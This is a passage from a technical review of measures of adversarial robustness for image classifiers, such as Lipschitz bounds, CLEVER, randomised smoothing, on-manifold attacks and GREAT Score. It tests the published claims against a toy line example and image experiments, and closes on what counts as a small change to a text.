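Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, give a version for networks whose last layer compares a feature vector with one weight vector per class. If the features move by at most $L$ per unit of L-infinity change in the input, the output cannot change within a distance of $m(x)/(2L)$. The 2 allows for the fact that two weight vectors of length one can differ by up to 2. (They also state a radius that depends only on $L$ and the angles between the weight vectors,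 and that supposedly holds for every input. It cannot hold for an input next to the decision boundary, which changes class after an arbitrarily small step. The formula works when the features point in exactly the direction of their class's weight vector.)

The CLEVER score replaces the true steepest slope with an estimate. It measures the slope at random points around the input, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the maximum slope from the steepest ones it finds. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, or the radius of the neighbourhood if that is smaller. The score is a distance, but Li and colleagues stress that it is not a certified radius. If the sampling misses a narrow, steep region, the score is too high.

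Randomised smoothing does give a certificate, but for a different classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, has the network classify many such noisy copies, and outputs the class with the most votes. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the next one has probability $p_B$, the winner cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

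where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$.

With two classes, this simplifies to $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $r$ from the input, a noisy copy of the input stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. Setting this probability equal to $p_A$ and solving for $r$ gives the formula. The theorem behind the certificate is that a flat boundary is the worst case, so no other shape with the same $p_A$ can bring the smoothed boundary closer to the input. The boundary in the line example is flat, so the certificate is again exactly $0.5/\sqrt{1+k^2}$.

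With a σ of 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the certified radius is about 0.58. The number of votes also limits this radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, or about 0.95.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also note that as the noise grows, the regions that belong to each class may shrink or drift, and the smoothed classifier tends to give one answer over large areas, which makes it considerably less accurate. The method also looks odd under the manifold hypothesis. On a picture with 4,096 pixels, noise with a σ of 0.25 has a typical length of 16, almost all of it in normal directions. To guarantee anything within a distance of about 1, the method relies on the network's predictions for images 16 away, which are far from any real photograph.

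### On-manifold robustness

If off-manifold inputs cannot occur, it makes more sense to look for errors on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues do this with a generative model, which consists of an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. They encode the image as $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$, then change the code instead of the pixels:

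$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

The result is again the attack's success rate, now at a latent budget η. The decoder generates every candidate, so each one lies on the manifold to the extent that the decoder has learned it.

A small change along the manifold can still move an image into another class, so they count a changed image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the network gets it wrong and the original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Nobody knows that distribution for real images, so in practice they train a separate generative model for each class and assume, for example, that whatever the decoder for 5s produces is a 5.

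The latent distance has no natural unit. In the line example, a decoder that sends the number $z$ to the point $(z, 0)$ gives an on-manifold distance of 0.5. One that sends $z$ to $(2z, 0)$ produces the same line but gives 0.25. Stutz and colleagues set both η and ε to 0.3, but the equal values don't mean that the two limits are equally strict. They maintain that a limit on the latent code is still much more meaningful than one on the pixels, which is probably true in the sense that it measures changes in slant or thickness.

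Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of units by using straight-line distance and counting only the points in the ball that lie on the manifold. This requires knowing the manifold, and on a Swiss roll it also includes points on the neighbouring layer.

They use this definition to relate on-manifold robustness to the ordinary kind. Let $R_{\mathrm{std}}$ be the ordinary error rate and $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$ the probability that the ball around a data point contains an error. Let $R_{\mathrm{in}}(\varepsilon)$ be the probability of an error among points of the ball on the manifold, and $R_{\mathrm{nor}}(\varepsilon)$ the probability of one among points reached by moving purely in normal directions. For a smooth, compact manifold and an ε below some limit that depends on the manifold, they prove that

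$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon) \le R_{\mathrm{std}} + R_{\mathrm{nor}}(\varepsilon) + R_{\mathrm{in}}(2\varepsilon) + \mathrm{NNR}(\varepsilon).$$

The last term, the nearby normal risk, covers points that are safe in the other respects but have a neighbour on the manifold, within 2ε, from which a purely normal step of at most ε leads to an error. The limit is 2ε because an attack moves the point by at most ε, and the nearest point on the manifold is at most another ε from there.

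For the classifier with $k=10$, positive data spread evenly between $x_1 = 0.5$ and $1.5$, and an ε of 0.1, the normal risk is 50%, because moving straight up or down reaches the boundary from every point with $x_1$ up to 1. The standard and on-manifold risks are zero. The nearby normal risk is 20%, from the points with $x_1$ between 1 and 1.2, so the bound is 70%, compared with a true adversarial risk of 50.5%.

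The extra term is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues construct a classifier for data on a segment of length 1, all of one class, whose boundary runs well above the segment except at many narrow dips. With an ε of 0.1, one can have 100 dips that each cover 0.0001 of the segment and come within 0.05 of it. Only 1% of the data lie directly under a dip, so the normal risk is 1%. But every data point is within 0.01 of a dip, measured along the segment, so a slightly slanted step reaches an error from anywhere and the adversarial risk is 100%. (Their abstract describes the normal risk as zero in this case. It only approaches zero as the dips multiply. At exactly zero, their own theorem removes the extra term, and the adversarial risk would have to be zero too.)

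Xian and colleagues let the attack use the whole ball but subtract a penalty from its objective, equal to λ times the squared distance between the altered input's features and the manifold for its class. They state that the ordinary robust risk exceeds the risk under this attack by at most a term proportional to 1/λ, because regions far from the manifold have negligible probability. The line example contradicts this. A large enough λ keeps the attack on the line, where the classifier with $k=10$ makes no errors, but an ordinary attack with an ε of 0.1 still succeeds on half the data. Robust risk depends on the worst point in each ball, however rare such points are, so regions of negligible probability can still raise it. In the abstract, they claim only that the bound covers regions of high density, which is easier to defend.

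### Scores averaged over generated samples

GREAT Score also relies on a generative model, but uses it to supply the data. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into samples of a chosen class $c$. Each sample receives the score

$$g(G(z)) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\max\Big\{f_c(G(z)) - \max_{k\neq c} f_k(G(z)),\ 0\Big\},$$

where the $f_k$ are now confidences between 0 and 1. The average over the samples is the GREAT Score. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer with full confidence scores about 1.25. The method needs no attack and only one pass through the network per sample, so it works on systems that reveal nothing but their outputs. Li and colleagues prove that $32e\ln(2/\delta)/a^2$ samples are enough to put the average within $a$ of its long-run value with probability $1-\delta$. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, that is about 32,000 samples.

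They also present a theorem that the long-run value is a certified lower bound on the average smallest perturbation in the L2 norm. As stated, it is false. Let the generator reproduce the evenly spread positive data on the line, and let the classifier turn its score $s = x_1 + k x_2$ into the confidences $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and $1/(1+e^{s})$. All the samples have $x_2 = 0$, so $k$ has no effect on the confidences, and the GREAT Score is 0.57 for every $k$. The average smallest perturbation is 1 for $k=0$ but only 0.1 for $k=10$. (The theorem is about inputs between 0 and 1. Shifting and shrinking the example to fit changes the figures, but $k$ still has no effect on the score.)

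A true lower bound would need a limit on how fast the confidences change away from the samples. Without that limit, making the network more confident can raise the score. For instance, multiplying $s$ by 10 raises it without changing any decision or distance. Li and colleagues partly deal with this by fitting such a scaling factor to perturbations from known attacks. The score may still rank real networks sensibly if confidence and robustness go together in practice, which only experiments can show.

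The table compares the measures on the line example. The two measures marked with an asterisk are for the evenly spread positive data, and the others are for the nearest point.

| Measure | What it returns | Premises | $k=0$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | distance | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1* | share of inputs | 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Lipschitz bound | guaranteed distance | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
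| CLEVER | estimated distance | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Randomised smoothing | guaranteed distance, smoothed classifier | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| On-manifold distance | distance in the latent code | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GREAT Score* | average scaled confidence gap | 1 (via the generator), 2, 3, 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Premise 1 is missing from most of the rows because the formulas also work for data that fill the whole space. For those measures, the manifold hypothesis is a reason to think that the right answer stays the same throughout the ball. On-manifold robustness, however, cannot be defined without a manifold. This measure does not need premise 4 as a separate assumption if the decoder is accurate, since every point it includes is then a possible input.

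### How the share of vulnerable data grows

Huang's preprint presents a general theory, without experiments, that makes the manifold part of the definition of robustness. The theory starts from a data manifold $\mathcal{M}$, a probability distribution μ on it, and a function $f$ that is positive where the network's answer stays correct.

The central object is the escape energy. For each data point $x$, one considers all the paths by which an attack may leave $x$ and reach the boundary where $f = 0$, and measures how far from $x$ each path first meets the boundary. The escape energy is the lowest such value:

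$$\phi(x) = \inf\big\{\,p(x, \xi(\tau)) : \xi \in \mathcal{A}_x\big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_x$ is the set of allowed paths, $\tau$ is the moment when the path ξ first meets the boundary, and $p$ measures the size of the change. If $p$ is an ordinary norm and every path is allowed, φ is the smallest perturbation. In the line example, if paths must stay on the line, φ is the on-manifold distance. Huang also allows $p$ to be a perceptual distance or the effort of editing a latent code, so premises 3 and 4 become explicit choices of $p$ and $\mathcal{A}_x$.

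The escape set at budget δ contains the data points that an attack can push to the boundary within that budget:

$$X_\delta = \{x \in \mathcal{M} : \phi(x) \le \delta\}.$$

The probability $\mu(X_\delta)$ is the share of the data that is vulnerable. For data that the network classifies correctly, this share equals one minus the robust accuracy at radius ε = δ. Huang objects to reporting robust accuracy at only one radius, because that gives a single point on a curve.

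For the evenly spread data on the line, the vulnerable share is $\delta\sqrt{1+k^2} - 0.5$, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With $k=0$, no data are vulnerable up to a budget of 0.5, and all are vulnerable at a budget of 1.5. With $k=10$, the share starts to rise at about 0.05 and reaches 1 at about 0.15. The tilt therefore makes the curve start rising at about a tenth of the budget and climb about ten times as fast.

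Huang's main result about this curve concerns how much more of the data becomes vulnerable when the budget rises slightly, from δ to δ + $t$. On each part of the manifold where φ behaves in a uniform way, the increase lies between two constant multiples of

$$t^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{m-d}{\beta}.$$

Here $m$ is the dimension of the manifold, $d$ is the number of directions along it in which φ is level to first order, and β is the power with which φ rises in the other directions. In the ordinary case, φ rises steadily in one direction and is level in the rest, so γ is 1 and doubling the extra budget doubles the newly vulnerable share. If φ rises steadily in every direction from a single point of a three-dimensional manifold, γ is 3, and doubling the extra budget multiplies the share by eight. If φ rises quadratically in one direction and is level in the rest, γ is 1/2.

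Huang states the law for almost every budget, but these unusual exponents must be rarer than his presentation suggests. The vulnerable share never falls as the budget grows, and by a theorem of Lebesgue, a curve that never falls has a finite slope almost everywhere. An exponent of 1/2 means an infinite slope, so it can occur only at exceptional budgets. An exponent above 1 means a slope of zero. If part of the manifold has such an exponent at almost every budget, it can add to the vulnerable share only at the exceptional ones. For a curve that rises smoothly, the exponent is 1 nearly everywhere.

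A separate part of the theory covers what a given attack can find. An attack follows local information, such as the gradient of a loss, which may point away from the quickest route to the boundary. Huang shows that the progress guaranteed per unit of path length is proportional to the cosine of a bound on the angle between the attack's direction and the quickest one. A bound of 60 degrees halves the guaranteed progress, and at 90 degrees no progress is guaranteed. A network can therefore look robust even though the boundary is close, because its gradients point the attack in the wrong direction.

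The theory depends on twelve numbered assumptions besides its basic setting. The setting requires a compact manifold whose tangent directions vary continuously, and a distribution that has a density on it, although the density need not be continuous. Without a density, the theory would have no smooth growth to describe, because the vulnerable share of a finite set of points can only rise in jumps. Photographs might approximately meet this condition if the hypothesis holds for them, but texts of limited length do not, because there are only finitely many.

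## Do the measures work on images?

The manifold hypothesis predicts that adversarial examples for image classifiers mostly lie off the data manifold, because training teaches a network little about the space outside the manifold. If so, a network's robustness to them should have little to do with how accurately it classifies ordinary images. Stutz and colleagues tested both predictions, and their results are one of the main reasons for treating robustness on and off the manifold as separate properties.

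### Robustness on and off the manifold

To tell whether an altered image has left the manifold, researchers need to know where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues therefore made a data set, FONTS, by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them to produce images of 28 by 28 pixels. A known formula turns the letter, typeface and transformations into an image, so they could search for the valid image nearest to any altered one. They also used three collections of real images, EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). The manifolds of these collections are unknown, so the team used the class-by-class generative models described earlier.

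They attacked each network by changing either the pixels or the latent code by up to 0.3. On FONTS, the valid image nearest to a pixel-based adversarial example was almost always the original picture. The example's distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold almost at right angles. For EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and found the same result.

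Adversarial examples also existed on the manifold, but they were much harder to find. An ordinary perturbation looks like random noise, while the on-manifold attacks removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

The main experiment varied the amount of training data between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount. With more data, the test error (the share of unseen images that a network gets wrong) and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. The exception was networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples, a method known as adversarial training. Their robustness did vary with test error. In the line example from the previous section, low test error also does not imply robustness to ordinary attacks, since the classifier has no test error for any $k$, however close its boundary runs to the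 data.

A flat relationship can also arise when an attack nearly always succeeds, because there is then no variation to explain. A pixel limit of 0.3 is large enough that this could have happened here. But Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiment with L2 attacks and with adversarial examples made for a different network, both of which succeed less often, and the results were similar, at least on FONTS and EMNIST.

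The results for on-manifold attacks are clearest where the manifold is known exactly. The link with test error is weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated examples are not close enough to the mistakes networks make. On CelebA, most of the generated faces are not very realistic.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, as other researchers had argued they do, because more data improved accuracy without harming robustness in any given type of network. Adversarial training does reduce accuracy, which they attribute to the extra work of learning noise patterns that never occur in the data. On FONTS, 1.5 to 2 times as many training images made up for the loss.

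### Why attacks leave the manifold

The right angles are less informative than they look, because an attack that ignored the manifold would also seem to leave it at right angles. A FONTS letter in a given typeface has six directions of variation among 784 dimensions, so a perturbation chosen at random would have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold, and its distance from the manifold would be over 99% of its length. Even for the 50-dimensional approximation on EMNIST, that distance would be 97% of the length.

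Stutz and colleagues argue that attacks point away from the manifold more directly than chance would predict. If training has made the loss equally low everywhere on the manifold near an image, the loss has no slope in any tangent direction. It then rises fastest in a direction exactly normal to the manifold, and attacks follow that direction.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give a fuller account of how the decision boundary comes to lie so close to the data. They picture the boundary as a thin sheet lying almost flat against the whole image manifold, rather than a wall between a cluster of cats and a cluster of dogs. Shallow dimples in the sheet pass below the cats and above the dogs. Training first pulls the sheet towards the manifold, within a few passes through the data, and then slowly forms the dimples.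 Because the dimples are shallow, an attack needs only a short step straight up or down to cross the boundary. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

Both phases are clear in a small network trained on points along a line in a plane, or on a flat sheet in a cube. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, which fits the account. But the distance was already small before training.

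For real images, they also measured how close the attacks are to perpendicular to the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of the part along the manifold is high when the attack is nearly perpendicular. For a random direction in $n$ dimensions and a $k$-dimensional manifold, this ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$. They then ran a second attack that could move only along the manifold and recorded how much farther it had to go than an unrestricted attack.

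| Data set | Dimension of learned manifold | Ratio, random direction | Ratio, adversarial perturbation | Distance of on-manifold attack relative to unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Shamir and colleagues present the greater distance as support for their model. However, the last two columns measure nearly the same thing. Over short distances a network's score is roughly linear, with some slope $g$. An unrestricted attack has to travel the margin divided by $\|g\|$, and an attack along the manifold has to travel the margin divided by the length of the part of $g$ that runs along it. The second distance exceeds the first by exactly the ratio in the fourth column. That ratio is close to what a random direction gives on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on MNIST the attacks are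 a good deal less perpendicular than chance. (They suggest that this is because a linear classifier can already sort MNIST well.)

The measurements on real images therefore give little evidence that networks are especially sensitive in normal directions. Attacks leave the manifold mainly because nearly all directions leave it, as in the version of the line example with 10,000 small weights. This is enough to explain why adversarial examples are so close to the original images and mostly off the manifold, even if the boundary doesn't follow the manifold's shape.

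### Errors on the manifold

In high dimensions, a network can classify nearly all real data correctly and still make errors close to real data points on the manifold, so leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation for adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) with data on two concentric spheres, where the task is to identify which sphere a point is on. The manifold is known exactly, and they still found adversarial examples on it.

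The geometry of spheres explains why. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one millionth of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The errors are farthest from most points when they form a single round cap. Even then, half of all points on the sphere lie within about 0.21 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. If errors are a million times rarer, covering only one part in $10^{12}$ of the surface, the distance rises only to about 0.31.

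This qualifies the claim by Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". On-manifold errors are test errors in the sense that they occur where data can occur, and the fewer there are, the farther away the nearest one is. But test error is an average over the data, while robustness depends on the worst nearby point, so a network can have almost no test error and still have poor robustness. How much this matters for photographs depends on their intrinsic dimension. The lowest estimate for ImageNet is 26, and on a 26-dimensional sphere an error rate of one in a million allows a typical distance of about 0.85 to the nearest error, which is much less alarming.

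Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, looked for such errors in real images. One of their attacks changes the latent code of a generative model, much as Stutz and colleagues did. They compared it with PGD (projected gradient descent), the step-by-step pixel attack described in the previous section. They also trained networks against each attack and against both. The table gives the percentage of images the networks still classified correctly, first under the pixel attack and then under the latent attack.

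| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 / 10.7 | 5.4 / 3.4 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Against pixel attacks | 95.5 / 15.5 | 50.2 / 8.5 | 38.9 / 7.2 |
| Against latent attacks | 2.1 / 96.8 | 3.2 / 26.7 | 0.0 / 27.5 |
| Against both | 95.7 / 96.0 | 49.8 / 28.5 | 37.9 / 20.5 |

Xiao and colleagues say in their abstract that on-manifold examples have a higher success rate on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. For ordinary training, this is true only of CIFAR-10. For networks trained against pixel attacks, it is true of all three data sets, but a network is to be expected to do worse against an attack it was not trained against. The two attacks also differ in size. The latent attack has no limit on how far the pixels may change, and Xiao and colleagues chose its budget by looking at the quality of the images.

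The stronger result is that the two kinds of training barely protect against each other's attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network in the second row scores 47 percentage points higher than the one in the third row under the pixel attack, but 18 points lower under the latent attack. The table is also evidence against equating on-manifold robustness with low test error. The network trained against latent attacks classifies only 78.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.8% for the network with ordinary training, yet it is far more robust to latent attacks. The relationship that Stutz and colleagues found holds when the amount of data varies but the training method stays the same.

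A second attack by Xiao and colleagues does limit the size of the change. It restricts the perturbation to either the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. Ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks were 12% accurate in the first case and 22% in the second, so the attack did more damage along the directions in which the images vary most. These 500 directions are a loose substitute for a manifold whose estimated dimension is around 20, but comparing equal numbers of directions removes the advantage that normal directions usually have from being more numerous.

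Attackers also have a practical reason to stay near the manifold. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, report that perturbations kept closer to the manifold are more likely to fool networks other than the one the attacker used to design them.

### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that images contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class, and that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Using them would improve accuracy, so training a network only for accuracy would favor them. In the line example, by contrast, the direction off the line carries no information, so a network is wrong to rely on it.

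Their main experiment, in the two-class version that Shamir and colleagues describe, starts with a network trained to tell cats from guacamole. One turns each training image into an adversarial example that this network assigns to the other class, then trains a new network on only the altered images, each labelled with that other class. To a person, every label is wrong, since the cats are labelled guacamole and the guacamole is labelled cat. Yet the new network classifies a good share of unaltered cats as cats. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called them guacamole, so it must have learned from something in the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs.

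Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. The altered images form a new surface, shifted slightly up or down from the original depending on the class the first network assigns them. A boundary that fits this surface is close to the first network's boundary, so it also works on the original images. They regard the two explanations as compatible, and associate fragile features with directions off the manifold. This can only be approximately right, because fragile features are predictive, and a coordinate that never varies in the data cannot predict anything.

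Suppose we change the line example slightly, so that $x_2$ is 0.01 for every positive point and −0.01 for every negative one. This small difference is enough for a classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ to get all the data right, but a step slightly longer than 0.01 changes its prediction. A classifier that uses $x_1$ is just as accurate and at least 50 times as robust.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when a network needs a feature that varies little in the data. They call directions in which the data vary a lot "on-manifold" and those in which they vary a little "off-manifold". In their example, a classifier has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes the birds in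 these cases, although it contributes little variance. The ideal classifier uses both features and keeps a wide margin between the two classes.

Ordinary training takes a very long time to find that classifier. The loss curves most sharply in the high-variance directions, so the step size has to be small. Steps that small make very little progress in the low-variance directions, where the loss is nearly flat. For the simple linear models they analyse, the number of steps needed grows with the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations. If wing length varies 100 times as much as the other feature, learning to use the other feature properly takes about 10,000 times as long. Meanwhile the training loss is already low and accuracy is high, so there is no obvious reason to continue. The line example is the limiting case, in which the second feature does not vary at all and training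 never corrects its weight.

Unlike the count of normal directions, this account explains why earlier researchers, cited by Haldar and colleagues, did not get the robustness they expected when they compressed the data to remove unused dimensions. It also predicts that ordinary training should produce robust networks if it goes on long enough, and Haldar and colleagues report that it does. After 1,000 passes through the data with an optimiser that adapts its step size to the curvature, a network with ordinary training had a robust accuracy of about 80% on MNIST at an ε of 0.3, where earlier work had found 3.5%. After 4,000 passes with a standard optimiser, a CIFAR-10 network reached about 60% at an ε of 8/255, or 0.03. They compare this with 47% for adversarial training.

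These figures need confirmation from stronger attacks. They come from PGD, which follows the slope of the loss, and Stutz and colleagues point out that a well-trained network's loss may be too close to zero to provide a useful slope. Thousands of further training passes will bring the loss even closer to zero, so PGD may be failing because it has too little slope to follow, even though the boundary is still close. The improvement also disappeared when the networks contained batch normalisation, a very common component that rescales the signals between layers. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to such networks tending towards a different kind of margin.

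The idea of fragile features implies that the second of the four premises, that the right answer does not change under small steps, depends on human judgment as well as geometry. When a network follows a real statistical pattern, its answer fits the data and is wrong only because people, who decide what the right answer is, do not use that pattern.

### The region a network assigns to a class

Another line of research studies all the images a network would classify as a cat, whether or not they resemble photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images it assigns to that class with confidence above 0.9. They sample this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the confidence passes 0.9.

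They estimate dimension in two ways. One is the two-neighbour method described earlier, which gives only lower bounds when the dimension is high. The other is the participation ratio, calculated from the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal directions of the samples:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The table gives the results for images with 3,072 pixel values each. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

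| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Region of a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Regions of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP's region for "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |

The same pattern appears in larger images, which have 150,528 pixel values. The participation ratio is about 20 for the photographs in an ImageNet class and over 130,000 for a standard network's region. In CLIP, the region for a caption of random letters is as large as the region for a bedroom. Nearly all the sampled images look like noise to people.

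Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. A region that fills almost all of image space is bound to be close to any image, including photographs of other things. They support this with a simplified model, in which the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a $D$-dimensional cube of side 1. In each direction, the squared gap between a random image and the centre of the ellipsoid averages 1/6. In the $D-d$ directions that the ellipsoid does not extend into, the whole gap remains. In the other $d$ directions, the image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius $R$ counts. The expected squared distance is therefore about

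$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2.$$

In their simulation, with semi-axes between 6 and 30, it falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives about 11 for the second, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. But the fall depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. With an effective radius of 1, the formula gives about 512 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 468 for a full-dimensional one, so a region can have all 3,072 dimensions and still be far from almost every point in the space.

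They then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy under the AutoAttack ensemble. The standard network classified 94.8% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at an ε of 8/255. A 2023 network, among the most robust, reached 71.07%. Across the networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower-dimensional region and a greater distance from random images to that region. In the most robust networks, a few samples for the classes with the lowest dimensions looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

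The perceptual manifold is a different kind of object from the data manifold, despite the name. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 0.9 for one image, it stays above 0.9 for small enough changes in every direction. Except at the edges of the cube, the region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The estimates measure how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions. The region also has full dimension for people, who still see a cat when a photograph contains faint noise. The figure of about 20 is for photographs that occur, and the set of all images that people would accept as cats must be much larger.

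The sampling also connects the two predictions. When slight changes to noise are enough to make a network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. A high ratio for a standard network therefore adds little to the finding that its region is close to random images. The correlation with robust accuracy is more informative, because that accuracy comes from separate attacks on real photographs, but it does not show which causes which. Adversarial training may both push the region away from the photographs of other classes and shrink its spread. The samples do show that standard networks are confident about a vast number of images that nobody would recognise, and that the more robust networks in the test differ in the images they are confident about as well as in their scores.

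### Limits that apply even to images

Any measure that uses the manifold has to use a learned version of it, which has errors. In the experiments of Shamir and colleagues, the autoencoder's reconstruction of a CIFAR-10 image was on average 7.88 away from the original, about 26 times as far as the nearest adversarial example (about 0.3). They also report a mean squared error that would imply a distance of about 0.55, which is still larger than 0.3. Their attacks avoid part of this problem by starting from the original image and taking only the directions from the learned manifold, but those directions may still be wrong.

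A better generative model may not solve this. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) searched for image changes that alter a network's decision and make sense to a person, such as turning one animal into another. They argue that powerful generators can produce images that stay on the learned manifold and still fool the network without any meaningful change. They blame the distance measure, because neither pixel distance nor distance in an ordinary network's inner layers matches human perception. This is a problem for the third premise, that distance ranks changes by how much they matter, and staying on the manifold does not fix it.

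The perturbation ball may also contain images whose right answer has changed. In the L-infinity norm this is certain once ε reaches 0.5, because every image can then become the same uniform grey, and no network can give that grey image the right answer for every class. It can also happen when ε is well below 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made small changes to which certain networks were provably robust, but which altered the class according to human judges. The networks kept their original answers, which were now wrong. A high robust accuracy may therefore partly reflect insensitivity to changes that alter the right answer.

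Rankings can depend on the norm as well as on the manifold. In the line example, a classifier with a single off-line weight of 10 and one with 10,000 off-line weights of 0.1 were equally robust in the L2 norm. Raising the single weight to 11 makes that classifier slightly less robust than the other in the L2 norm, but it is still more robust by a factor of over 80 in the L-infinity norm. Choosing the correct norm requires knowing something about how inputs will change.

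Some of these objections have reasonable replies. Stutz and colleagues do not count an image whose true class has changed as an adversarial example, and so they reject a theoretical argument that robustness and accuracy must conflict. But nobody can judge the true class of every point in the ball, so in practice researchers use a small ε. At 8/255, each pixel can change by up to about 3% of the brightness range, which changes the true class of few photographs. The main findings of Stutz and colleagues held for both L2 and L-infinity attacks, so at least some conclusions don't depend on the choice of norm, though rankings may.

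Another reply is that robustness within a crude ball has other benefits. Zaher and colleagues build their perceptual distance from the inner layers of adversarially robust networks, because those layers match human judgements of similarity better than the layers of ordinary networks do. Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for making machines perceive as people do. On this view, robustness within the ball is a minimum requirement, because a network that changes its answer when each pixel's value shifts by 3% has failed at something people find trivial, whatever the shape of the data manifold. This defence depends on everyone agreeing that the altered picture still shows the same thing.

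## What is a small change to a text?

A photograph can change by almost any amount, however slight. A text consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the smallest possible change is to replace, add or remove one token. For text, this casts doubt on three of the four premises: that small steps don't change the right answer, that distance ranks changes by how much they matter, and that every point in the perturbation ball is an input someone could give the model.

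Digital photographs are not continuous either, but their steps are so small that this hardly matters. Words have no intermediate levels between them, whereas a stored pixel usually has 256 brightness levels, so its smallest change is 0.4% of the range. At an ε of 8/255, a mid-grey pixel can take 17 values, so the ball around a mid-grey picture of 4,096 pixels contains about $10^{5040}$ pictures that a computer can store. Every other point in the ball is within half a level per pixel of one of these pictures and looks the same.

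Small changes are easier to check exhaustively in text than in images. A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about two million neighbours one edit away: roughly a million replacements, a million insertions and at most 20 deletions. One can run a small classifier on all of them and find every change in its output, whereas an attack on an image classifier may miss some. It is harder to determine which outputs are correct, because most of the two million texts are gibberish and somebody would have to decide which of the rest still mean the same as the original.

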